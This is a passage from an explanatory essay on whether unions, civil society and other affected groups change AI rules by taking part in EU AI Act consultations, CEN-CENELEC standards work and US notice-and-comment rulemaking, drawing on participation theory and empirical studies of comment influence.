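# Do Affected Groups Given a Seat in AI Rulemaking Change the Outcome?

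## Roles in rulemaking and how influence is measured

Public participation in rulemaking means giving people outside the body that writes a rule some part in writing it. For artificial intelligence, the rule may be a statute, an agency regulation, a technical standard, or the policy under which a hospital or police force buys and uses software. Participants may send a letter, sit in on meetings, advise, draft or vote. Those who invite them usually argue that people who will live under a rule should have a say in it. Whether their participation changes the rule is a separate question that is harder to answer.

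*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes two very different roles that residents of New Haven, Connecticut, had in the same process in the late 1960s. The city was seeking money from Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban districts, and about 300 residents came to a public meeting on its proposal. When members of a parents' association from the Hill neighbourhood demanded to know why residents had not helped draft it, the official in charge replied that this was only a bid for planning money and that residents would be involved later. Officials then took a show of hands on each item, which one observer likened to asking who favours motherhood. Angry residents went on to demand control. A corporation of Hill residents took over preparing the plan, received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, and held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board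 that would review the plan.

Officials could ignore what residents said at the meeting, but the board could pass nothing without at least one resident's vote. The city council still had the final say, because the federal government would not fund a plan without the council's approval. A majority of seats shows only who could decide. To know whether residents changed the plan, one would also have to know what the officials would have written on their own.

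### The affected and their spokesmen

An affected group is the people whose rights, work or treatment a rule on AI will change, such as drivers whose pay an algorithm sets or benefit claimants whom software flags for investigation. The State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation* reprints the core values of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run consultations. Those values start from the belief that people affected by a decision have a right to be involved in it.

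Affected people seldom sit on committees themselves. Organisations such as trade unions, disability charities and digital rights groups do so on their behalf. Some of these have members who elect the leadership and can remove it, while others answer mainly to a board and its funders. An organisation's demands are therefore evidence of what affected people want, but the quality of that evidence varies. It was often poor in the Model Cities programme. A 1968 federal staff study, summarised by Arnstein, found that most city agencies were not working with groups that represented their neighbourhoods. The participants came largely from the upwardly mobile working class, and their consent was little evidence of what the young, the unemployed or the poorest residents thought.

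Comments on US federal rules also differ by who sends them. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on rules of every kind and used language models to label each group's main concerns. Labour unions wrote mostly about safety (39%) and economic costs (30%). Individuals wrote most about the environment (35%) and public health (20%), and their concerns were more varied than those of any organised group. The individuals were not necessarily workers, so the gap does not prove that unions misreport their members' concerns, but it is a reason not to treat union comments as if workers had written them.

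### From comment to veto

"Seat" can mean any of six roles, listed here from least to most formal power. A consultee sends written or oral comments but is absent when others settle the text. An observer may attend, and sometimes speak, but has no vote. An adviser sits on a panel whose opinion the decision-maker may reject. A drafter helps write the text that others will approve. A voting member votes on whether to adopt that text. The holder of a veto can stop a rule or a system by refusing consent. Actual influence does not always follow this order, because a drafter who picks the wording can shape a standard more than a member who votes once on the finished document.

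Arnstein ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how far citizens could determine the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are pretences in which officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees or try to correct their attitudes. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because they let people hear and be heard while officials keep the decision. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens some of the power to decide. Participation can include a vote and still be tokenism, as in Arnstein's example of placation, where a few hand-picked poor people sit on a board whose majority can outvote them.

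A veto can make up for having a minority of votes. In Philadelphia, residents held five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee, a smaller share than in New Haven. But the city's agency could not submit a plan to the council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences.

IAP2's Spectrum of Public Participation dates from 1998, and consultants and officials now commonly use its terms. It has five levels (inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower), each with a promise to the public. At "involve", officials promise to reflect the public's concerns in the options they develop and to report how the input influenced the decision. At "collaborate", they promise to follow advice as far as possible, and at "empower", to implement whatever the public decides. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, used the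 spectrum to classify three governments' consultations on AI. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the scheme shows participation only at its most constructive and has no place for bad faith or broken promises, which is where Arnstein's ladder begins. IAP2 is now revising the spectrum. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), whose author took part in the discussions, a working group recommended in July 2026 that "inform" should no longer be a level, since one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision.

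The roles line up only roughly with the two schemes:

| Role | Nearest rung of the ladder | Nearest level of the spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultee | Consultation | Consult |
| Observer | Informing; consultation if the observer may speak | Inform or consult |
| Adviser | Placation | Involve; collaborate if officials promise to follow advice as far as possible |
| Drafter | Partnership, if both sides agree the ground rules | Collaborate |
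| Voting member | Placation in a minority, delegated power in a majority | Collaborate; empower in a majority |
| Holder of a veto | Partnership or delegated power | Collaborate; empower if nobody can override the veto |

Both schemes rank participants by power rather than by results. In one of Arnstein's own cases, consultation alone worked. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents, who had no vote, told the planners something they did not know, which was that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners then agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions.

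### Three ways of making a rule

In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Council (the governments of the member states) and the elected Parliament amend it. The three then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues before Parliament and Council adopt it. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, list the ways others can take part, which are open or closed Commission consultations, hearings in Parliament, and informal lobbying of national and EU officials. The broadest consultation on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020. It covered a White Paper of policy options, and the Commission did not propose a legal text until the following year. Later consultations drew fewer replies. Outside groups have no vote at any stage, so a union or rights group takes part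 as a consultee, occasionally as an adviser, and otherwise by persuading those who can vote.

In the United States, Congress passes a statute and an agency turns it into specific binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Courts have read the Act as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, but an agency can do so without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments, often ones they reject, to build a record that will survive in court. The 40 federal AI dockets that Tran and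 colleagues studied include requests for information, which can end in guidance or a report rather than a binding rule.

European technical standards come from private bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission, and firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the EU law it covers. Experts in a technical committee draft the standard by consensus, while "mirror" committees in each country work out national positions. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment and the national members cast weighted votes. If the draft needs technical rework, it goes to a second, formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. The Commission then reviews the standard against the law before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

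Outsiders can take part in this procedure in several ways, all of them limited. They can join a national committee, sometimes for a fee, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*. They can also comment at the enquiry without belonging to a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The Annex III organisations, four EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms, may attend technical committees as observers.

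Commenters now have less chance to change some AI standards before publication. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, under pressure to deliver delayed standards for the AI Act, decided that a draft could be published directly after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so even a comment that convinced the committee might not change the published text. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. The same package asked the AI committee to set up small drafting groups of already active experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), which favours people who were already taking part.

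### Measuring influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a definition of influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Influence in this sense is causal, so testing for it requires knowing what the text would have looked like without the group. That text can't be observed, so researchers approach the problem in several ways.

The simplest method is to list the differences between the proposed and final rules and look for each one in the comments. Spangher and colleagues used software to do this for 6,954 US rulemakings. About 57% of the proposed provisions survived, most of them unchanged. The final text directly took up wording from 11% of the comments that the researchers had linked to a modified provision, and from 26% of those linked to a newly added one. These percentages exclude comments that weren't linked to a change.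 In a blind check, human reviewers confirmed 80% of the borrowings that the software had found. A more basic weakness is that comparing drafts shows when a change was made but not who caused it. Several commenters may have asked for the same words, and the agency's lawyers may have wanted them anyway.

Preference attainment is the share of a group's demands that appear in the final text, whatever put them there. Where positions lie along a scale, researchers can measure distances instead. One formula, which Dür credits to Schneider and Baltz, is

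influence = |ideal − initial| − |ideal − final|

If a group wants a strictness of 10, and the rule moves from 4 in the first draft to 6 in the final text, the group has gained 2 points. If the draft had already been at 6, the gain would be zero, even though the final rule would be the same. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that the choice of baseline also matters in practice, because estimates of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, which is the rule that would apply if the new one failed.

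Preference attainment can detect influence through any channel, including a private dinner, and works across many cases. Its weakness is that it relies on groups' stated demands. Groups ask for more than they expect to get, so a stated position may be a bargaining position. A simple count also gives equal weight to a clause the group would fight for and one it added as an afterthought, so a group that wins only a fifth of its demands may have won every one it cared about. Even when a rule matches a group's demands, the match does not show that the group caused the outcome. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's similar warning that a rule that suits firms does not by itself prove that they captured the regulator.

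Process tracing follows a clause through successive drafts, documents and interviews to find what changed it. Philadelphia's Model Cities application is a clear example. The city's version gave residents a weak advisory role. A spokesman threatened a neighbourhood protest, the residents handed over a substitute section, and the application that went to Washington contained it word for word. The evidence is rarely this complete. When bargaining happens behind closed doors and documents are missing, a strict researcher may wrongly conclude that a group had no influence. Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as influence. Dür describes a forum of oil companies that helped to defeat an EU compensation fund for oil spills, yet the case study rated it not particularly influential because its gains were technical. The method is also slow, so researchers study few cases and tend to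 pick high-profile ones.

The remaining method is to ask the people involved. Interviews and surveys can capture every channel of influence at once, but they record who is reputed to have influence. Lobbyists exaggerate their impact to their members or hide it from their rivals, and officials deny that anyone swayed them. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, and business lobbyists say the same of campaign groups. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. He recommends combining them, but concedes that this leaves open what to do when they disagree.

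### A worked example

Suppose a union federation makes ten demands on a draft regulation for software that allocates shifts, and four of them appear in the final text. Its preference attainment is 4/10, or 40%. But two of the four, a duty to tell workers about the software and a duty to keep logs, were already in the draft. The third gave inspectors access to the system, which the data protection authority also wanted, and the ministry needed the authority's agreement. The fourth requires a manager to review any dismissal the software recommends. It is the only one of the ten demands whose adoption could plausibly be credited to the federation alone, and researchers would still have to trace its origin, because an official may have thought of it independently.

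Yet one in ten may understate the federation's influence. The federation might have persuaded the authority to take up inspectors' access. It might also have protected clauses already in the draft. More than four in ten proposed provisions in US rules disappear before the final version, according to Spangher and colleagues. If employers lobbied to strike out the logging duty and the federation's evidence saved it, a comparison of drafts would not show that influence.

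The larger error in this direction comes from starting the comparison too late. If the ministry had put the logging duty into its first draft because the federation's lawyers had briefed it a year earlier, every comparison with later drafts would count that clause as unchanged. Dür describes a directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. A researcher might conclude that interest groups were ineffective, when they had settled its contents before the Commission approved the proposal. Officials may also anticipate a group's reaction, as the Commission probably does with farm lobbies, so a group can have influence without any contact.

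A comparison of AI Act drafts that begins with the 2021 proposal leaves out anyone who persuaded the Commission in 2020. Replies to the White Paper consultation provide an earlier baseline, but only for those who submitted their views in writing. Researchers who rely on drafts will therefore tend to underrate the groups with the best early access. By comparison, a group that arrived late with a public list of demands and won a few of them may look more influential than it was.

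## Three views of what a seat does

When a union asks for a clause and the next draft contains it, people tend to explain the change in one of three ways. Officials, standards bodies and some participants hold the information view, that the union told the drafters something they needed to know or raised an objection they could not ignore. Many campaigners and some scholars lean toward the legitimation view, that the drafters would have written much the same text anyway and invited the union so that the result would look fair. Others take the leverage view and point to what the union had besides its seat, such as a vote, a right to sue, an ally in parliament or the threat of a strike. Each view can be true of a different clause in the same rule, so the disagreement is about which is most often true.

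### The information view

American administrative law has the most explicit version. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI and US agencies, says that affected parties can tell an agency what a rule will do in practice, find errors in its analysis and propose better alternatives. The agency must respond to significant objections, even unwelcome ones, and if it has no good answer, it has a reason to change the rule before a court strikes it down. The paper presents this as how the process works in theory, and notes how hard it is to weigh a layperson's heartfelt letter against a critique by expert lawyers. If information is what counts, the lawyers' critique should usually carry more weight. By the same standard, one driver's pay record showing that the software miscounts hours should outweigh a thousand letters calling it unfair.

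The European Commission puts more weight on breadth. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) quotes its 2021 guidelines, under which officials should seek "a whole spectrum of views" so that no single constituency can skew their conclusions. An official who has heard only from software vendors can't tell what the vendors left out. The Commission took the same approach when it planned the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments for companies whose models serve many purposes. In *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, it invited submissions from model developers, civil society, copyright holders and academics, and made the chairs of the working groups responsible for combining them.

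JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has a task group on inclusiveness, and ETUC handles the secretariat for its newsletter. In CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the group calls a process inclusive if every interested party can take part effectively and the drafters duly consider its concerns. It expects the resulting standards to reflect society's needs and so build trust in AI. Greater trust would fit the legitimation view equally well, because people may trust a standard more if they know unions took part, whether or not the unions influenced it.

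Technologists who worked alongside civil society representatives had no obvious reason to flatter them, which makes their accounts more persuasive. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) draws on interviews with several of them. Ansgar Koene chaired a group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that was writing a standard on algorithmic bias. Without the members who had no computing background, the standard would have lacked its annexes on how cultures and legal systems differ in their treatment of bias. David Filip, who convenes a working group on trustworthy AI at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), said that Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC had shaped the group's agenda by raising decent work when other members thought mainly about industry and innovation. Adam Leon Smith, a British member of JTC 21, valued outsiders who knew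 the subject at hand, so an expert on homelessness would help with a banking standard but an expert on voting rights might not. The interviewees were few, and the gains they described were to annexes and agendas, which guide firms more than they bind them.

Some participants claim larger gains. The European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023) credits civil society organisations with drafting key provisions of the AI Act and with persuading the Parliament that standard-setting needs human rights experts. Hickok and Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which campaigned on the Act, wrote the report to advise funders on supporting such work. The report describes the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, before the trilogue settled the final text. Two years later, CAIDP was much less satisfied with the code of practice. It belonged to three of the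 four working groups but complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

### The legitimation view

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned their field against "participation-washing". They drew examples from fields with longer experience of it, including development agencies that manufactured local consent, companies that invited users to "co-creation" sessions, and planning consultations that legitimised injustice. In machine learning, they argued, much participation is unpaid work. People who solve an image puzzle to log in to a website are improving commercial systems, often without knowing it. Consultation is brief, and the designers then move on. They used "participation as justice" to mean a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, and doubted that companies could manage this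 while trying to sell one product everywhere. They recommended asking for users' consent, paying them, and keeping a public database of failed participation.

Their paper is about designing software, but one of its examples also applies to rules. Some cities have begun to require participation workshops before they approve building projects. The experts who run the workshops may ignore what people ask for, and the developer still complies by holding one. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects this literature to Arnstein's ladder.

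Participation can also change the outcome without helping the participants. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s because involving users improved quality and cut time and costs. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the people who took part were very unlikely to gain any more power. Similarly, a union's comments could make a regulation on shift-allocating software clearer and easier to enforce without making it easier for workers to refuse a shift. A researcher counting changes to the text would record this as influence, even though the union's members might not notice any difference.

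Much of the argument is about who can keep taking part. A European or international standard takes two to five years to write, and one on AI takes closer to five, according to Filip and Saint-Aubin. Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard requires two to ten hours of work a month, with the most work when the committee settles disputed comments. Members who miss early meetings lose the standing to influence later ones. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress found that missing even one meeting could leave a newcomer confused about what the committee was discussing. Large companies pay staff to attend, while union officials fit meetings around other duties, so the better-funded side can outlast the other even if everyone acts in good faith.

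Saint-Aubin once commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers as an Annex III organisation, recalled that six years of work on another standard changed one line. Filip said that technologists and industry members are also "lucky" to see one to three lines of their own in a finished standard. These may therefore not be clear cases of nominal participation, and ANEC's result may have been close to normal for one member of a large committee. The imbalance comes from the number of members on each side.

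Several campaign groups have made this charge against the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, calls the process "Potemkin participation" because developers of AI models had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes a similar complaint. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations protested that the third draft had made measures against risks to fundamental rights voluntary. But BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) praises the chairs' openness and thanks them for a workshop with civil society. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 recalled that this was the only workshop for civil society, and that it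 was held at the end, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Both accounts can be right, since BEUC was commenting on how the chairs treated participants and van der Geest on what participants could still change.

Taking part in a consultation can protect a weak text from criticism, which makes it hard for campaigners to decide whether to stay. "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," one representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, but added that the minimum protections might drop further if civil society left. Reporters Without Borders did leave. Proving that a consultation shielded a text would require an example of someone using the consultation to defend it. The nearest example in the campaigners' evidence is a meeting in January 2025, when Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers,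 using the long list of invited organisations to argue for paying more attention to the companies.

### The leverage view

Two of Giovannini's cases bear directly on the information view. In the first, ANEC took part in drafting an international standard on the surface temperatures of household appliances, and had evidence from experts at burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to write the existing temperatures into the standard, Giovannini believes because safer materials would have cost more. In the second, the drafters of a European standard for lifts came mainly from five dominant manufacturers, and they chose a colour contrast for button panels that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal because it failed accessibility requirements. Consumers had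 good evidence on appliances, but nobody with the power to reject the text took their side, as the Commission did on lifts. Both accounts come from ANEC alone, and the manufacturers might explain their choices differently.

A vote gives a small minority little leverage. The national delegates who vote in CEN and CENELEC nearly always come from industry. Some national committees give civil society organisations votes, but industry outnumbers them there too. Annex III organisations can also appeal, but ANEC does so less often than it would like because each appeal takes so much work. Giovannini concluded that lawmakers should either increase funding substantially or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

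For a law such as the AI Act, civil society's leverage came mainly from allies in the Parliament. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote that ReclaimYourFace, a citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance, provided the foundation for a key provision, and that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, had endorsed it. They expected civil society's gains to be at risk in the trilogue, where it had no seat. They also ranked litigation among the most important skills once the Act takes effect, citing the cases the activist Max Schrems won under the EU's data protection law. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) is more critical of the finished Act. It argues that rights groups had little access to the Council and the trilogue while commercial lobbyists and security services had great influence, and that the text came out full of exceptions for law enforcement and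 migration. Both reports link access to results, but neither shows how access led to a particular clause.

Affected groups can change rules through outside pressure, without a seat. In early 2024 farmers protested in many EU countries, and on 1 February the EU's heads of government called on the Commission to address the farmers' concerns. The Commission proposed amendments to farm law on 15 March without a public consultation. Parliament adopted them on 24 April and the Council on 13 May. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had hurried because of the protests and the leaders' request. Few groups that AI rules affect could put the same pressure on a government. Benefit claimants whom software has flagged for investigation, for example, may not know who else has been flagged.

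Companies can gain leverage by refusing to cooperate. A voluntary code achieves little if the largest developers don't sign it, so the drafters of the code of practice had to keep them willing to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would not give the companies everything, but "enough to get them to sign". Civil society organisations could also walk out, but the code could take effect without them.

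Another explanation for failed demands is that legal and technical drafters need wording that somebody can apply, and broad claims about dignity or fairness are hard to turn into such wording, however powerful the group making them. James Davenport, a British representative on JTC 21, gave the example of applying a rule against sex discrimination to software that shortlists job applicants. The rule could require equal numbers of men and women on the list, the same proportions as among the applicants, or something else. British and EU law do not settle which, but, he said, "no answer is not good enough for a computer programme". Filip said that a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much surveillance is acceptable to prevent an injury. Members of JTC 21 therefore avoid such questions and write standards about procedures and documentation.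 Saint-Aubin, the union representative, agreed that standards should not replace law.

Statutes can include broad claims more easily because their wording can stay vague. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and left standards bodies or individual companies to decide what those words meant. EU law on recreational boats, by contrast, sets noise limits in decibels. A rights group can therefore get its wording into the Act and still see it lose its effect in the standard. Groups that ask for a specific threshold or duty should do better, but they can still lose, as ANEC did when it asked for a maximum surface temperature for appliances.

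### The case for limiting participation

Participation takes time, and an unregulated system may do harm in the meantime. In its opinion to the Ombudsman, the Commission said a public consultation normally runs 12 weeks and an impact assessment takes more than a year on average. Lack of expertise is another reason to limit participation. Davenport thought civil society could not help JTC 21 interpret the AI Act's requirements on fundamental rights, since nobody had yet defined acceptable risk in terms an engineer could use. Filip accepted that wider participation makes agreement slower but thought it worth the delay, partly because the groups left out would otherwise object later.

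The strongest argument is about who has the right to decide. Voters choose the Parliament and the governments in the Council, whereas a campaign group answers at most to its members. Filip said that balancing privacy against safety is normally a task for a legislature or a constitutional court. The Commission used a similar argument to defend omitting impact assessments from three urgent packages of legislation on sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling. It said that the Parliament and the Council were the main judges of whether they had enough evidence, and that they must have been satisfied because they had adopted the proposals or were well on the way to doing so.

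That reasoning is partly circular, because a majority can pass a law for political reasons without having seen good evidence for it. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) repeats her finding that the procedural failings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. She objected that "urgency" had no definition, so the Commission's leadership could apply it to anything. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission promised to keep derogations for cases of extreme urgency. But the urgency criteria the Ombudsman quotes from it include "political context creating a need for urgent action", which the civil society groups that had complained found too vague. The Commission had also told her that the evidence papers it publishes with urgent proposals would summarise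 stakeholders' input, but it left this out of the new policy.

Officials who limit open consultation can still consult selected groups. Kergueno and colleagues found that large corporations and American interests were over-represented in closed-door meetings on the Omnibus I sustainability package. The complainants said that "reality checks", the targeted consultations that the Commission offers for urgent proposals, usually involve only companies. Campaigners who dismiss many consultations as empty still went to the Ombudsman to defend the duty to hold them, because they expected private meetings to be worse.

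The argument from elections is also weaker for AI than for most subjects. Unelected private committees write the standards, and unelected independent experts chaired the drafting of the code of practice. Some of the people most exposed to AI systems, such as asylum seekers at a border, have no vote in the EU.

### Where the views part

The information view predicts that a specific, well-evidenced comment will change a text more often than a vague one, whoever sends it. If consultation mainly lends legitimacy, officials will cite comments but leave the rule alone, much as Aaronson and Moreno concluded that governments in three countries were not really listening to comments on AI. On the leverage view, officials' response depends on who can punish them for ignoring a good point. American courts can overturn a rule, while the European Commission describes its own consultation guidelines as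 not legally binding, so the same comment should be more likely to change a rule in Washington than in Brussels.

When a text does change, the cause could be the group's seat or an ally. Success in the Parliament cannot settle which, because the groups that gave evidence there usually had allies among its members too. Cases where a group had only one of the two are more useful. Consumer and union representatives in standards committees have a seat but few allies. In the AI Act's trilogue, civil society organisations had no seat, but the Parliament's negotiators could defend the clauses those organisations wanted.

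Simply comparing voters with observers would be a misleading way to judge whether a vote adds anything to observer status, because most voting members work for companies that also pay them to attend every meeting. Having a vote might matter less than having a salaried expert. The fairest test would be a committee that gave votes to existing observers while their staff and budget stayed the same.

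Finally, all three views depend on whether seat-holders speak for the people affected, and the evidence from standards work is not encouraging. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that work on AI policy how to reword the Act's ambiguous requirements and received no reply. Saint-Aubin found that national unions cared more about standards on health and safety than about AI. The Commission funds only one organisation for each Annex III category, so a standard for software used in schools has a funded representative for the environment but none for students. Interests can also conflict among those who are represented. Saint-Aubin preferred standards that require employers to negotiate with workers to standards that fix the same rule everywhere, because a uniform rule could leave workers in some countries worse off.

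## Do open calls for comment change policy?

Most research on whether comments change policy comes from the United States, where agencies publish the comments they receive alongside the proposed and final versions of each rule. Hardly any of it is about AI, but it gives a base rate for how often rules change after people comment on them. Without that base rate, it is easy to overestimate the effect of comments when a government changes a few lines.

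### Whose comments agencies act on

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. This is discouraging for a union or a patients' group, although the rules predate Regulations.gov, the website US agencies have used to collect comments since 2003.

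The subjects of the comments may explain part of the gap. In Spangher and colleagues' collection, industry wrote mainly about economic costs (63%) and law firms about legal authority (67%). A presidential order requires agencies to weigh costs, and courts require them to answer legal objections. Individuals' concerns are more varied and harder for an agency to address one by one.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded less often. Agencies replied in most detail to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy because of them.

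Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered and partly agreed with another 11%. In Love's study, a similar share of comment citations, one-third, came with a change to the binding text. Agencies used the commenter's wording 74% of the time when they agreed with a comment and 2.6% of the time when they disagreed. But the researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to any reply, partly because so many were copies of the same letter.

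None of these figures accounts for changes that agencies would have made anyway. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, come closest to estimating how common those are. They used software to split proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 obligations, each a clause that requires, forbids or permits something, and matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed. Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, and 51.5% of the rest, nearly all of which drew no comments. A group that asks for a change therefore has about an even chance of seeing the clause revised even if the EPA ignores its comment. Some revisions were only light editing, and the sample leans toward contentious rules.

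Within a single rulemaking, heavily discussed obligations were not revised more often by a margin that could be distinguished from chance. Part of the 17-point gap probably arises because some rules both attract more comments and change more. Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation did not clearly matter either. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter, though many obligations may have had both.

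Fan and Yao's result on organisations seems to contradict Yackee and Yackee. Organisations sent most of the comments on 57% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA changed in substance, compared with 87% of those it only edited. However, Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter test, organisations sent most of the comments on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to compare.

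How much a rule appears to change also depends on how researchers match proposed clauses to final ones. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that agencies removed obligations more than six times as often as they modified them. Fan and Yao counted a clause as surviving if the final rule contained a loosely similar one, and classed under 2% of clauses as dropped. The two studies covered different rules, but much of the gap probably comes from clauses that agencies kept but heavily rewrote. If a group had asked for such a clause to be removed, Leahey's method would count the request as successful, while Fan and Yao's would not.

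### Large numbers and powerful friends

Groups without lawyers can try to influence a rule by submitting more comments. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to submit identical or nearly identical comments. The campaigns concerned 22 EPA rules, and 363 of the campaigns were about one climate rule, the Clean Power Plan. The researchers coded the campaigns, a sample of other comments, the EPA's replies, and the proposed and final versions of each rule. The EPA replied to the vast majority of campaigns, but the researchers found little consistency between what the campaigns wanted and how the final rules changed.

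Famous cases give the impression that comments change policy. In 2015 the EPA's administrator told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported its proposed rule on protected waters, and the agency soon adopted it. But about 90% of those comments came from campaigns, which were asking for something the EPA already wanted to do. A better example is the Federal Communications Commission's 2014 proposal to let internet providers sell faster access, which the commission changed in the direction most commenters had demanded.

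Workers' organisations rarely run mass comment campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* takes a breakdown of sponsors from the same research, in which environmental groups ran 411 campaigns and unions and workers' rights groups ran 10.

Support from politicians may help a campaign more than the number of people who comment. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, links lobbying success to the number of members of Congress that a coalition mobilises. Those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, and rarely with the public interest groups that run most campaigns. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the final rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, cited comments from committee chairs and majority-party members no more often than those from other members of Congress,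 and cited better comments more often. This seems to conflict with *Policy Influence*, but Kinnard did not measure how often the rules changed because of a member's comment.

Allies who aren't politicians can also help. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies changed rules especially when comments came from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

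### Three governments ask about AI

Aaronson and Moreno examined calls for comment in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which all published the comments they received. Some governments, such as Canada's, don't publish comments, so these three are probably not the least open. For each call, Aaronson and Moreno asked how and when the government approached its citizens, what background material it gave them, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

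| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Questions on AI models that anyone can download |
| Comments open | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 (447 public) | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
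| Non-profits and civil society | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| What followed | Interim response, 17 January 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 |

None of the three governments advertised its call for comment widely. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration announced its call at Washington think tanks and in the official gazette, and asked respondents nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before comments opened but did not attach it to the call, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia did the most outreach, with eleven roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people. Australians may also have been readier to comment because the inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that had used software to claim welfare debts unlawfully, published its findings while the call was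 open.

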